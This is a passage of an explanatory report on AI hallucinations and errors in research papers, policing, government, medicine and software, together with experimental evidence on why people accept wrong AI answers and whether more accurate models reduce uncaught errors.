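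Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited a similar number of papers, including many not yet peer-reviewed, and estimated that they contained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. Topaz's figures imply far fewer. Even at his early 2026 rate of about 57 fake references per 10,000 papers, 2.5 million papers would contain only about 14,000. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in method. According to Practical Neurology, Topaz's team excluded references without an identifier from PubMed, an index of medical research, and did not estimate how many fakes it had missed. Both audits found a steep rise, but their estimates of the total could be off by a factor of about ten.

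Neither audit can prove where a particular reference came from. Topaz's team lists deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell fake research) as other possible causes. Yin found more fakes in papers whose language showed signs of AI-assisted writing, which makes AI a likely cause of much of the rise. Researchers misused sources long before chatbots. In a 2015 review, Jergas and Baethge found that about a quarter of the citations checked in medical journals misrepresented the cited work in some way. But those works existed, so a reader could find the error by reading them.

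AI researchers have made the same mistakes. GPTZero scanned more than 4,000 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and found fabricated references in at least 53, although each paper had been assigned at least three reviewers (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with such references at three language processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent one. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 30 fabricated references in 14 papers.

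Conference organizers have responded to hallucinated references in different ways. The NeurIPS board said that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content, since the authors may only have asked a model to format them. The organizers of ACL 2026, a language-processing conference, rejected more than 100 papers they had already accepted, after experts confirmed that some of the references did not exist. ICLR, another AI conference, hired GPTZero to screen submissions, and says that reviewers who post very poor reviews containing hallucinated references can have their own papers rejected.

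The NeurIPS board is right that a garbled reference doesn't change an experiment's results. But readers can't tell whether the authors garbled the reference to a paper they had read or cited one that never existed.

The board's guess about formatting fits other cases. In July 2026 the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary on the ageing brain whose authors had used Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed ID numbers into formatted references. They had not checked the results, and most of the dozen or so references could not be traced, according to 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？*. Deloitte's Australian firm had also used AI to complete and format citations. An ID number gives no clue to a paper's title or authors. Ordinary reference software looks the number up in a database, but a language model that doesn't do so has to guess, and its guess is perfectly formatted. It is tempting to check these references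 only lightly because formatting them looks like clerical work.

Topaz began his audit after a similar experience. He had used a chatbot to polish a commentary. He knew the risk and checked every reference, but the journal's editor still found a fake one.

### Policing and government

In October 2025 a safety committee in Birmingham, England, barred fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa, relying partly on a police report. The report mentioned a match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. Checking West Ham's past fixtures would have exposed the error. The chief constable of West Midlands Police, Craig Guildford, first told MPs that the error came from a Google search, then admitted in January 2026 that it came from the chatbot Copilot. He retired days later, after the home secretary said she had lost confidence in him. Inspectors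 found several other faults in the police evidence, so the chatbot's error alone does not explain the ban.

Absurd errors are easier to catch than plausible ones. Police in Heber City, Utah, were testing software that drafts reports from body-camera recordings when it produced a report in which an officer turned into a frog. The camera had picked up the sound of a Disney film playing in the background. An officer could hardly miss that error, but might well miss one that changed "I didn't" to "I did".

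In May 2025 a US government commission on children's health published a report that cited several studies that do not exist. Reporters at the news site NOTUS found this out by looking up the references and contacting the supposed authors. The White House blamed "formatting issues", and the government issued a corrected version. It never publicly established how the false references got in, though some of the links contained traces of ChatGPT.

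Newfoundland and Labrador had problems with an education plan as well as its health plan. Canada's public broadcaster reported that the education plan contained at least 15 citations to sources that did not seem to exist. One was a 2008 film that appears in a university's style guide as a made-up citation example. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five cases involving governments.

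### Medicine

Many clinics now use AI to transcribe consultations and draft the notes. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues ran about 13,000 short recordings through OpenAI's Whisper speech-recognition model and compared the transcripts with the audio. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. The researchers judged 38% of these invented passages harmful, for example because they added violence to an innocent remark. The recordings were research interviews, not consultations, and newer models may do better.

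The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that a medical transcription tool built on Whisper deleted the original audio. The tool's maker said this was for data safety. A doctor who reads the note right after the appointment can still compare it with memory, but nobody can check it against the recording a month later.

AI drafts also leave things out. A Yale study of first-year medical students found that AI-generated notes often omitted important details such as how long symptoms had lasted, according to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*. Omissions may be harder to notice than invented details, as they were in Park and colleagues' experiment.

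An AI error can stay in a medical record even after someone notices it. In 2025 a London patient was invited to diabetic eye screening although he did not have diabetes. An AI summary in his medical record had wrongly listed diabetes and suspected heart disease, and had given the hospital's location as "Health City". The health service said that a member of staff had noticed and corrected the errors, but had then been distracted and saved the original version by mistake. The patient lost some time, but the same entry could have done more harm if a doctor had relied on it when prescribing.

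### Software

Programmers usually have a colleague review their code and run automated tests before release, so software should be well protected against AI errors. These checks are needed because AI models can write insecure code. In 2025 the security company Veracode gave more than 100 models the same 80 coding tasks and found security flaws in 45% of the results. Veracode, which sells tools that find such flaws, tested code that no one had reviewed, so its figure does not show how many flaws reach users.

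One faulty change that did get through cost about $1.8 million. In February 2026 Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending service, updated the code that sets the value of its customers' collateral. One of the tokens was worth about 1.12 units of the currency ether, or roughly $2,200. The new code didn't multiply by ether's price in dollars, so it valued the token at $1.12. Automated traders paid off customers' loans for almost nothing and took the collateral, leaving Moonwell with the bad debt.

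The change's records listed Anthropic's Claude as a co-author, though this does not prove that Claude wrote the faulty line. People had reviewed the change, and the service's token holders had voted for it. As with EY's loyalty points, anyone who compared the new value with a known price would have seen the error at once.

### How an error spreads

Correcting the original document doesn't correct the documents that cite it. Writers often take a reference from someone else's list without opening the source, and each new citation makes the reference look better established. The organizers of the ACL conference warn of "ghost references" that spread this way.

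GPTZero traced a false citation in the EY report to a blog post on a British financial technology site. The post put the value of unused loyalty points at more than $200 billion and listed a 2022 McKinsey report that does not exist. Six months later, EY published the same figure and listed the same nonexistent report. The *Canberra Times* then referred to EY's report in an article that more than 60 Australian newspapers carried. When GPTZero asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity how long it takes to detect loyalty fraud, all three drew on EY's report.

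The evidence for the first link in this chain is the matching title and nearly identical wording. EY may have copied the blog, or both may have used chatbots that invented the same plausible title. In the later links, people and chatbots relied on the EY report, but they may not have repeated the $200 billion figure at every step.

A chatbot that searches the web may summarize the faulty report and pick up its errors, probably more often if the report carries a well-known firm's name. The text may also end up in the training data of later models. If dozens of newspapers repeat a false claim, a model will tend to learn it as it would learn a true one.

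Topaz worries that fake references in medical papers will influence how patients are treated. This is plausible, because doctors' guidelines draw on reviews of earlier research, and his team found about 57% more fake references per paper in reviews than in other papers. However, a fake reference attached to a true claim would do little harm.

Dubious figures can spread without AI. In an article urging accountants to verify AI output, Ghani writes that "multiple studies" put business losses from AI hallucinations at $67 billion in 2024, but names none of them.

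### Workslop

Most poor AI work never reaches the public, but colleagues have to deal with it. In September 2025, researchers at the workplace coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab popularized the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. An example is a long, tidy meeting summary that leaves out the decisions made.

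In a survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers, 40% said they had received workslop in the past month. Recipients reported spending an average of almost two hours on each incident. The researchers valued this time at $186 a month per affected worker. For a company of 10,000 people, that comes to 10,000 × 0.4 × $186 × 12, or about $9 million a year.

The company-wide figure depends heavily on respondents' memories and guesses. Recipients often can't tell whether a colleague used AI, and may blame AI for bad work done without it. BetterUp also benefits if employers believe their staff work together poorly.

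Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, published a survey of 3,200 employees and managers in January 2026. The company estimated that people lose nearly 40% of the time AI saves them to correcting and rewriting its output. That time is mostly spent by people fixing their own AI drafts, so it can't be added to BetterUp's figure for the burden on colleagues. If both surveys are roughly right, AI still saves its users time overall, but some of that saving comes from shifting work to whoever receives the output. Colleagues also sent each other poor work before chatbots, and neither survey measured how much time that took.

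## Why do people accept wrong answers?

Unlike courts and journalists, experimenters can count the errors people miss, because they plant errors in the AI's advice or choose a task they know the AI will fail.

### How many wrong answers get through?

Between June and August 2025, researchers in Pakistan gave 44 doctors 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with the option of consulting ChatGPT's recommendations. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The researchers gave a random half of them sound recommendations for every case and the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average diagnostic scores of 84.9% for the first group and 73.3% for the second, a gap of 14 percentage points after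 statistical adjustment.

That average covers all six cases, but both groups received sound advice on three of them. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each of the other three. Only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

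In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people attempted seven puzzles alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer on some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the rest, with a short justification either way.

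People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 79.8% of its wrong answers. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves.

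The 80% figure overstates the harm, because many of these people would have chosen the tempting wrong answer anyway. The chatbot's errors lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all the puzzles. Assuming the errors did no harm where people didn't consult the chatbot, they turned a net 27 of every 100 answers from right to wrong where people did (14.3 ÷ 0.528). That is still a large effect, and the people affected had little sense of it. Average confidence was 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

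In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some of them worked on a business case designed so that GPT-4, then the leading model, would get it wrong. Solving it meant comparing a spreadsheet with interview notes. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants reached the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI, according to Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026). On tasks that suited the model, consultants with AI worked about 25% faster and produced better work. GPT-4 is now obsolete, and a current model might well solve that case, but the people who accepted GPT-4's answer were skilled professionals doing something close to their normal work.

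Errors that researchers plant may be easier or harder to spot than the errors a model makes by itself. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used a model's own errors. The trial gave 46 doctors in dermatology 16 questions each. The doctors first answered alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with the medical sources it cited, judged whether each source supported that answer, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

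In a study by Chanda and colleagues, there were 48 occasions when a doctor's initial answer was right and the AI's was wrong. The doctors kept their right answer 31 times, or 64.6%. They kept it 23 times out of 25 when they thought none of the citations supported the AI's answer, but only 8 times out of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. Doctors whom the AI had already half convinced may have been more willing to see support in its sources, so the citations may explain only part of the difference.

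People in experiments usually lose nothing by being wrong, so they may be less careful than they would be at work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which some doctors had a chatbot's help with their consultations. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish their notes from those of doctors without the chatbot, which suggests that they didn't copy its assessments wholesale. The result doesn't show what they did when an assessment was wrong.

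### Complacency and rare errors

Someone who has checked twenty answers and found nothing wrong has some reason to check the next one less carefully. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong, and on those even the most experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time. But every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the study can't show how much those suggestions contributed to the deference.

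In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people performed simulated flight tasks while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. People whose system had constant reliability missed far more of its failures than people whose system's reliability varied. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, people missed few failures. Complacency in that experiment therefore required both constant reliability and other tasks, and most people who use a chatbot at work face both conditions.

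The evidence from generative AI is more limited. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of clinicians who use it to draft documents, reports that they checked about 70% of the drafted content on average. Clinicians who trusted the tools more checked less completely, and those who had found errors checked more. These are the clinicians' own estimates, and some may have sensibly focused on passages where errors are likely. *Recalibrating academic expertise in the age of generative AI* cites research in which professionals who used AI writing assistants scrutinized the text at first but gradually accepted it with less thought.

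A run of answers probably only has to seem correct to produce this effect. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which people answered questions with advice from a language model. When they learned the right answer after each question, they adjusted their reliance to the model's accuracy within a few rounds. Outside the laboratory such feedback may be rare, because people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know. Someone who doesn't realize that a model is unreliable has no reason to rely on it less. The analyst who sent out the wrong debt figure got no feedback until someone complained, so until then the summary would have looked to her like another success.

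Errors also become harder to find as they become rarer. If one output in 100 is wrong and each check takes five minutes, a person who checks everything spends more than eight hours for each error found. It is hard to stay alert for that long. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for a particular type of object. They missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did, largely because they had become quick to decide that nothing was there.

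The same percentages may not hold for reading text, but the effect is a reason to think that the planted-error experiments understate the problem. The recommendations in Pakistan were flawed in half the cases, Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, and 30% of the later mammogram suggestions were wrong. Current chatbots make errors much less often on routine questions, so their users get far less practice at noticing errors and have less reason to expect them.

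### Persuasive answers

Fluent, confident wording can make errors harder to notice. In Park and colleagues' experiment on moral reasoning, people flagged fewer errors when the AI sounded sure of itself. *The Decision to Verify* cites a study in which people who mainly used a chatbot to find information were more confident even when their accuracy was low. Several thought the chatbot was more reliable than a web search because its answers "sounded reasonable". *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it a plausible concern that fluency misleads doctors in the same way, but none of the clinical studies it identified tested this directly.

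Adding reasons to an answer doesn't reliably stop people from accepting wrong ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that an AI's explanations sometimes increase people's trust in wrong recommendations. Citations may have had this effect on the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study. An explanation comes from the same source as the answer, so it makes the answer easier to check only if readers can check the explanation too. The review also reports that people defer more as independent checking gets harder, so they tend to be least critical where a second opinion would be most useful.

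People may also accept wrong answers because they see the machine's answer before forming their own. They may then look for reasons to agree with it and never think of the alternatives. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' trial, who had to answer first, kept nearly two thirds of their right answers when the AI was wrong. Shaw and Nave's participants, who could ask the chatbot straight away, rejected only a fifth of its wrong answers. But this comparison can't settle whether order matters, because doctors answering questions in their own specialty differ in too many other ways from people solving trick puzzles.

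In a 2026 trial, Everett and colleagues randomly assigned whether doctors received an AI's opinion before or after working on a case. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that both orders improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. Seeing the AI's opinion first therefore doesn't cancel its benefits, but overall accuracy can't show which order leads doctors to miss more of the AI's errors.

People can accept a wrong answer from an AI even when they already know the right one. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people could decline to answer a question, and the AI's advice was usually wrong. Those who had the advice almost never declined. When they were not paid for accuracy, they answered more questions than people who had no AI but got fewer right. Some of them must have replaced answers they knew, or could have worked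 out, with the AI's confident wrong ones.

### Time pressure and responsibility

Shaw and Nave's second experiment found no sign that a time limit made people defer more to a chatbot, although people who have let an AI's error through often blame a deadline. In the experiment, 228 people had 30 seconds for each puzzle and 257 had as long as they liked. Those with the time limit consulted the chatbot slightly less often and followed 72.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 74.6% for the others. The time limit did make people worse at the puzzles.

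This experiment may not capture how deadlines lead people to accept wrong answers at work. People can check a puzzle by thinking about it again, but checking a report means opening the balance sheet or looking up a case, and someone short of time can skip that step entirely. Which checks people skip probably depends on what others will notice.

*When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) reports six experiments on this question, with 1,370 participants who played employees using AI. In the first, participants checked four AI-written social media posts against a clothing shop's instructions. One post wrongly said that the shop was open around the clock, and another wrongly promised free shipping on every order. The researchers told some participants to check thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. They told the others that a basic check was enough and that the posts would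 go out without review.

Participants who felt less accountable for checking reported more complacency, and more complacent participants were more likely to approve the two wrong posts. Complacency had no detectable effect on decisions about the two correct posts. A later experiment found no link between low accountability and participants' belief that the AI knew better than they did. Le and Kunz conclude that people fail to check mainly because they don't expect to be held accountable for it, and only secondarily because the work is demanding.

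The effect is modest. In the first experiment, perceived accountability and experience with AI together explained 7% of the variation in complacency. Le and Kunz also seem to have based their main analysis on how accountable people felt rather than on which instructions they received. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more, whatever their manager tells them. Only 160 of the participants, all in one experiment, were recruited as workers in the relevant industry (retail).

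When participants handled a customer's refund request, feeling unaccountable clearly increased their complacency only when they faced both a complicated procedure and several other urgent tasks. This fits the flight simulations, in which people missed the machine's failures when they had other work to do.

People may also check less when they share work. In another of the experiments, an AI assistant scheduled a clinic's appointments and left out a break a doctor had requested. When participants believed their work depended on a team, the complacent ones were less willing to check the AI's output, even though the instructions warned that mistakes could disrupt everybody. Complacency had no detectable effect on willingness among participants who believed they were working independently. Le and Kunz think that team members assume someone else will look after quality. They measured willingness,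 not actual checking, but the Delaware lawyer who left his citations to a junior colleague and a paralegal seems to have made the same assumption.

In the last experiment, an AI wrongly rejected a customer's warranty claim. Complacent participants were more inclined than others to accept the AI's decision if their employer would judge them on whether they followed the procedure. If they would be judged on the result, complacency made no clear difference. Staff who are asked only to confirm that they have reviewed an AI's draft may therefore do so without checking it carefully.

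### Who is most at risk?

Novices are more likely than experts to accept wrong advice, and the radiologists show how easily a manager could overlook this:

| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

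The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were right, but experience made a large difference when the suggestions were wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists' performance fell by nearly 37 points. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with incorrect AI output more often.

Expertise probably helps only with errors that require expertise to notice. In Le and Kunz's study, 160 retail workers read an AI-written summary of customer reviews that praised a product's colour options, which no review had mentioned. Anyone could have caught this error by comparing the summary with the reviews. Years in retail made no detectable difference to whether workers accepted the summary, but each additional point on a scale of how ready they felt to use AI roughly doubled the odds that they would accept it.

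In Shaw and Nave's experiments, too, people who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often and followed more of its wrong answers. People who scored higher on a short reasoning test followed fewer wrong answers in the first experiment, but this result did not replicate in the second. People who enjoy effortful thinking did better on the puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, apparently because they consulted it less often. When they did consult it, they weren't reliably better at rejecting its wrong answers.

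The evidence so far on whether training protects people is discouraging. The doctors in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course, and the errors still lowered their scores considerably. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show whether untrained doctors would have done even worse. At Boston Consulting Group, one of the two AI groups had received an overview of how to write prompts, and both groups did worse than the consultants without AI. Neither result settles whether training in general helps, because writing good prompts is a different skill from finding errors.

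Most people know that AI makes mistakes. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Seventy per cent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. About three quarters of those who answered a question on checking said that they check its output at least some of the time, which could include people who check only one answer in fifty. Knowing that AI makes mistakes also does not tell people which answers are wrong and need checking against the source.

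Learning about particular errors seems to help more. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, 238 of 450 people were told after each puzzle whether they had got it right, and earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without feedback or payment, but still accepted more than half. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they had become more discerning, not just more suspicious. Because the same people got both feedback and payment, the experiment can't show which mattered more. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, paying people for accuracy made them rely on the AI less, but they were still much more willing to answer than people who had no AI.

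### Why do people also reject good advice?

Some research has found that people can also rely too little on algorithms. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasting errors often preferred a human forecaster, even after seeing that the algorithm was more accurate. They called this algorithm aversion. Other researchers have since found cases of "algorithm appreciation", where people give more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person.

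*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of 50 physicians in which doctors seem to have ignored good advice from a language model. Those who could use the model scored a median of 76% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group, so doctors who had adopted its answers would have gained far more than two points. Some may have distrusted the model, and others may have asked it less useful questions than the researchers did.

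The same people can rely on AI too much in some cases and too little in others. In a trial by Chanda and colleagues, doctors abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one 17 times and stuck with a wrong answer when the AI had the right one 61 times. Underreliance was more common partly because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong, which gave the doctors more opportunities to reject good advice.

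In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was correct on 75% of trials. People overrode correct advice on 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice on 9.7%. They therefore rejected about 28% of the correct advice (underreliance, 20.8 ÷ 75) and accepted about 61% of the wrong advice (overreliance, (25 − 9.7) ÷ 25). They rejected wrong advice only somewhat more often than correct advice. Even if every rejection of wrong advice had led to the correct answer, their accuracy would have been about 64% (75 − 20.8 + 9.7), lower than the 75% they would have reached by accepting everything. More detailed displays of the AI's advice changed how often people followed it but didn't help them tell correct advice from wrong. Telling these people to trust the AI less would have led them to reject more correct advice as well as more wrong advice.

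Whether people trust AI too much or too little seems to depend largely on whether they see its errors. The people who turned against Dietvorst and colleagues' algorithm had watched it fail, but people who accept a chatbot's wrong answers mostly never learn that the answers were wrong. Whether people already have an answer probably matters too. A doctor with a diagnosis in mind has to give it up to follow an AI that disagrees, whereas someone with no answer yet has to do extra work to ignore the AI. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) lists further influences from earlier research, including whether the task seems objective, whether people can override the result, and whether they have heard the algorithm described as a novice or an expert.

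Anthis and colleagues also measured how strongly people react to errors they do see. They showed 577 US adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five went wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. Bids averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

Someone who expected the same success rate on the new diagram, and cared only about average winnings, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants may have bid less because they were cautious, or because they had to write the tool's instructions and doubted themselves as much as the AI. Still, their bids fell much too little as errors increased. Going from one error to five lowered bids by 6 cents instead of 20, so people undervalued the tool most when it was most reliable.

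## Do more accurate models solve the problem?

Accepting an AI's output without checking it can be sensible. If the AI is usually right, and often better at the task than the person using it, checking everything wastes time and may introduce mistakes. Most people trust a spreadsheet's sums without redoing them by hand, and this is not usually considered overreliance. On this view, the fake cases and invented references came from a few years when models were weak, and the concern will fade as models improve.

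The best objection to worrying about overreliance is that more accurate models will solve the problem, and much of it is right. How far it holds depends on how much effort a check takes, which errors it catches and how much is at stake, as well as on how often the model is wrong.

### When is a check worth making?

A check is worth making when it costs less than the loss it prevents on average, that is, when *c* < *p* × *d* × *L*. Here *c* is the cost of the check, *p* is the chance that the output contains an error, *d* is the chance that the check catches the error, and *L* is the loss if nobody catches it.

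Suppose a check costs $50 of an analyst's time and catches 80% of errors, and an uncaught error costs $2,000. If 5% of outputs are wrong, each check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $2,000 = $80, so she should make it. If a better model gets only 1% wrong, each check saves an average of $16, and she can reasonably skip it. The break-even error rate is just over 3%. But if an uncaught error would cost $20,000, each check saves an average of $160 even at a 1% error rate.

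So better models do make some checks unnecessary, but *p* is the chance of error in the output she is about to use, which may be far from the model's average. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026), citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4% when the evaluation conditions changed. The model and the test are both dated, but the error rate was about 20 times as high under the new conditions. Someone who had learned to trust the model under the old ones would have had no warning that its accuracy had dropped.

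The loss may also fall on someone other than the person checking the output. If a $20,000 error would cost the analyst only $500, through an awkward meeting and some unpaid overtime, then at a 1% error rate the check is worth $4 to her and $160 to everyone combined. She would skip it because it isn't worth her time.

### Fewer errors per output, more in total

The total number of uncaught errors can grow even as models improve, if people respond by using them more and checking them less. When a team produces *N* outputs and checks a share *k* of them, *N* × *p* × (1 − *k* × *d*) errors get through. The figures below are again illustrative, and every check catches 80% of errors:

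| Scenario | Outputs | Share wrong | Share checked | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1,000 | 5% | 90% | 14 |
| Better model, same habits | 1,000 | 1% | 90% | about 3 |
| Better model, less checking | 1,000 | 1% | 20% | about 8 |
| Better model, more output | 4,000 | 1% | 90% | about 11 |
| Better model, more output and less checking | 4,000 | 1% | 20% | about 34 |

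With the more accurate model, producing more output or checking less still leaves fewer uncaught errors than the older model did, but doing both more than doubles the older model's number. Even then, the share of outputs with an uncaught error falls from 1.4% to 0.84%, so any one client is safer than before.

Someone who thinks the concern is overblown could accept all of this and still say the team has done nothing wrong. If each error costs $2,000 and each check $50, errors and checks cost $73 per output with the older model and about $27 in the last scenario. If the extra 3,000 outputs are useful, it may be reasonable to accept 20 more errors.

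That argument is convincing when the people who benefit also bear the losses, but in court they often don't. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of people who represent themselves in US federal civil cases, compared complaints that showed signs of AI writing with those that didn't. The complaints with signs of AI writing looked more polished, but courts dismissed them more often and they won no more often. AI may have made weak cases look stronger, or it may have led people to file cases they would otherwise have dropped. Some of those extra cases were presumably good ones that nobody could have afforded to bring before, but defendants have to answer the weak ones too.

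### How far have error rates fallen?

The best models' error rates have fallen a long way, though how far depends on the test. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions in fields such as law, health and business, and lets them decline to answer. A model's net score is the percentage it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. When the test launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The best net score was 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By autumn 2026 it was 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). The improvement is probably larger than these scores suggest, because that October the firm removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

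The same test produces a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, rather than among all its answers. It measures how often the model guesses when it should admit ignorance. The lowest recorded rate fell from 17% in the spring, on the Artificial Analysis page for the older questions, to 4% in the autumn. Gemini 4 Carbon, which has the top net score, has a hallucination rate of 11%. Its net score and this rate together imply that it gets about 59% of the questions right and about 5% wrong, and gives no full answer to the rest, so about 7% of the answers it gives are wrong. The questions are hard and test what models know without looking things up, so the figure for everyday work should be lower. Still, 7% is well above the 3% break-even point in the analyst's example.

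AI companies also publish their own figures. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement from September 2026, gives the new model a hallucination rate of 4.2% on an internal test, against 12.2% for its predecessor. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed these figures to 2% and 9.4% on launch day and then changed them back. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the technical documentation gave "barely any details" about the test and left out the number of questions. Either pair of figures shows a large drop, but nobody outside the company can tell what kind of work it applies to.

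*Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) counted errors in answers about stroke care. Seven models tested in October 2025 produced 19 hallucinations in total, nine of them from OpenAI's o3. Nine models tested in June 2026 produced six in total, and five of those models produced none. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was one of the five but still made a critical mistake, which shows that a model can be dangerously wrong without hallucinating.

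The most quoted hallucination rates for legal work are now old. In 2024 Matthew Dahl and colleagues reported that general chatbots hallucinated on 58% to 88% of specific questions about federal cases. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Varun Magesh and colleagues then found rates of 17% to 33% in commercial tools that search legal documents before answering. Both teams tested systems that have since been replaced or heavily revised, so neither range applies to the tools lawyers use today.

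Progress on legal citations has also been uneven. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites research that found no consistent fall in the rate of hallucinated citations across eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. If the fall in recorded court cases during 2026 is real, it suggests that things have improved since then.

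### The errors that remain are harder to catch

Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes US court records, has set out what it takes to find different mistakes in AI legal work. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, lists four:

| Mistake | Example | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Fake citation | A case that does not exist | A lookup in a free database |
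| Misstated case | A real case that does not support the point | A careful reading of the case |
| Bad law | A real case that a later court overturned or set aside | A citator, a service that tracks what later courts did with a case |
| Weak argument | A needless concession, or a strong argument left out | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

A simple lookup can catch only fake citations. Free Law Project's software can compare every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its database and flag those it can't find. Someone still has to check the results, because UNC Law Library notes that commercial databases have occasionally linked a fake case to a real one with the same citation.

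A legal answer can be wrong in a way that only a specialist would notice. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of an answer that cites a federal rule for a 30-day deadline to appeal. The rule does set a 30-day deadline, but the answer is too broad, because parties generally have 60 days in civil cases that involve the US government. A litigant who looked up the rule and read only its first sentence would think the answer was right.

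Weak arguments are even harder to catch. In 2026 Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, tested AI-written briefs using real case law and federal court records. According to Hicks, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that had been set aside. Suppose a tenant's brief concedes that the rent was late, to sound reasonable, when the landlord has no proof. The tenant could lose because of that concession even if every citation in the brief is correct.

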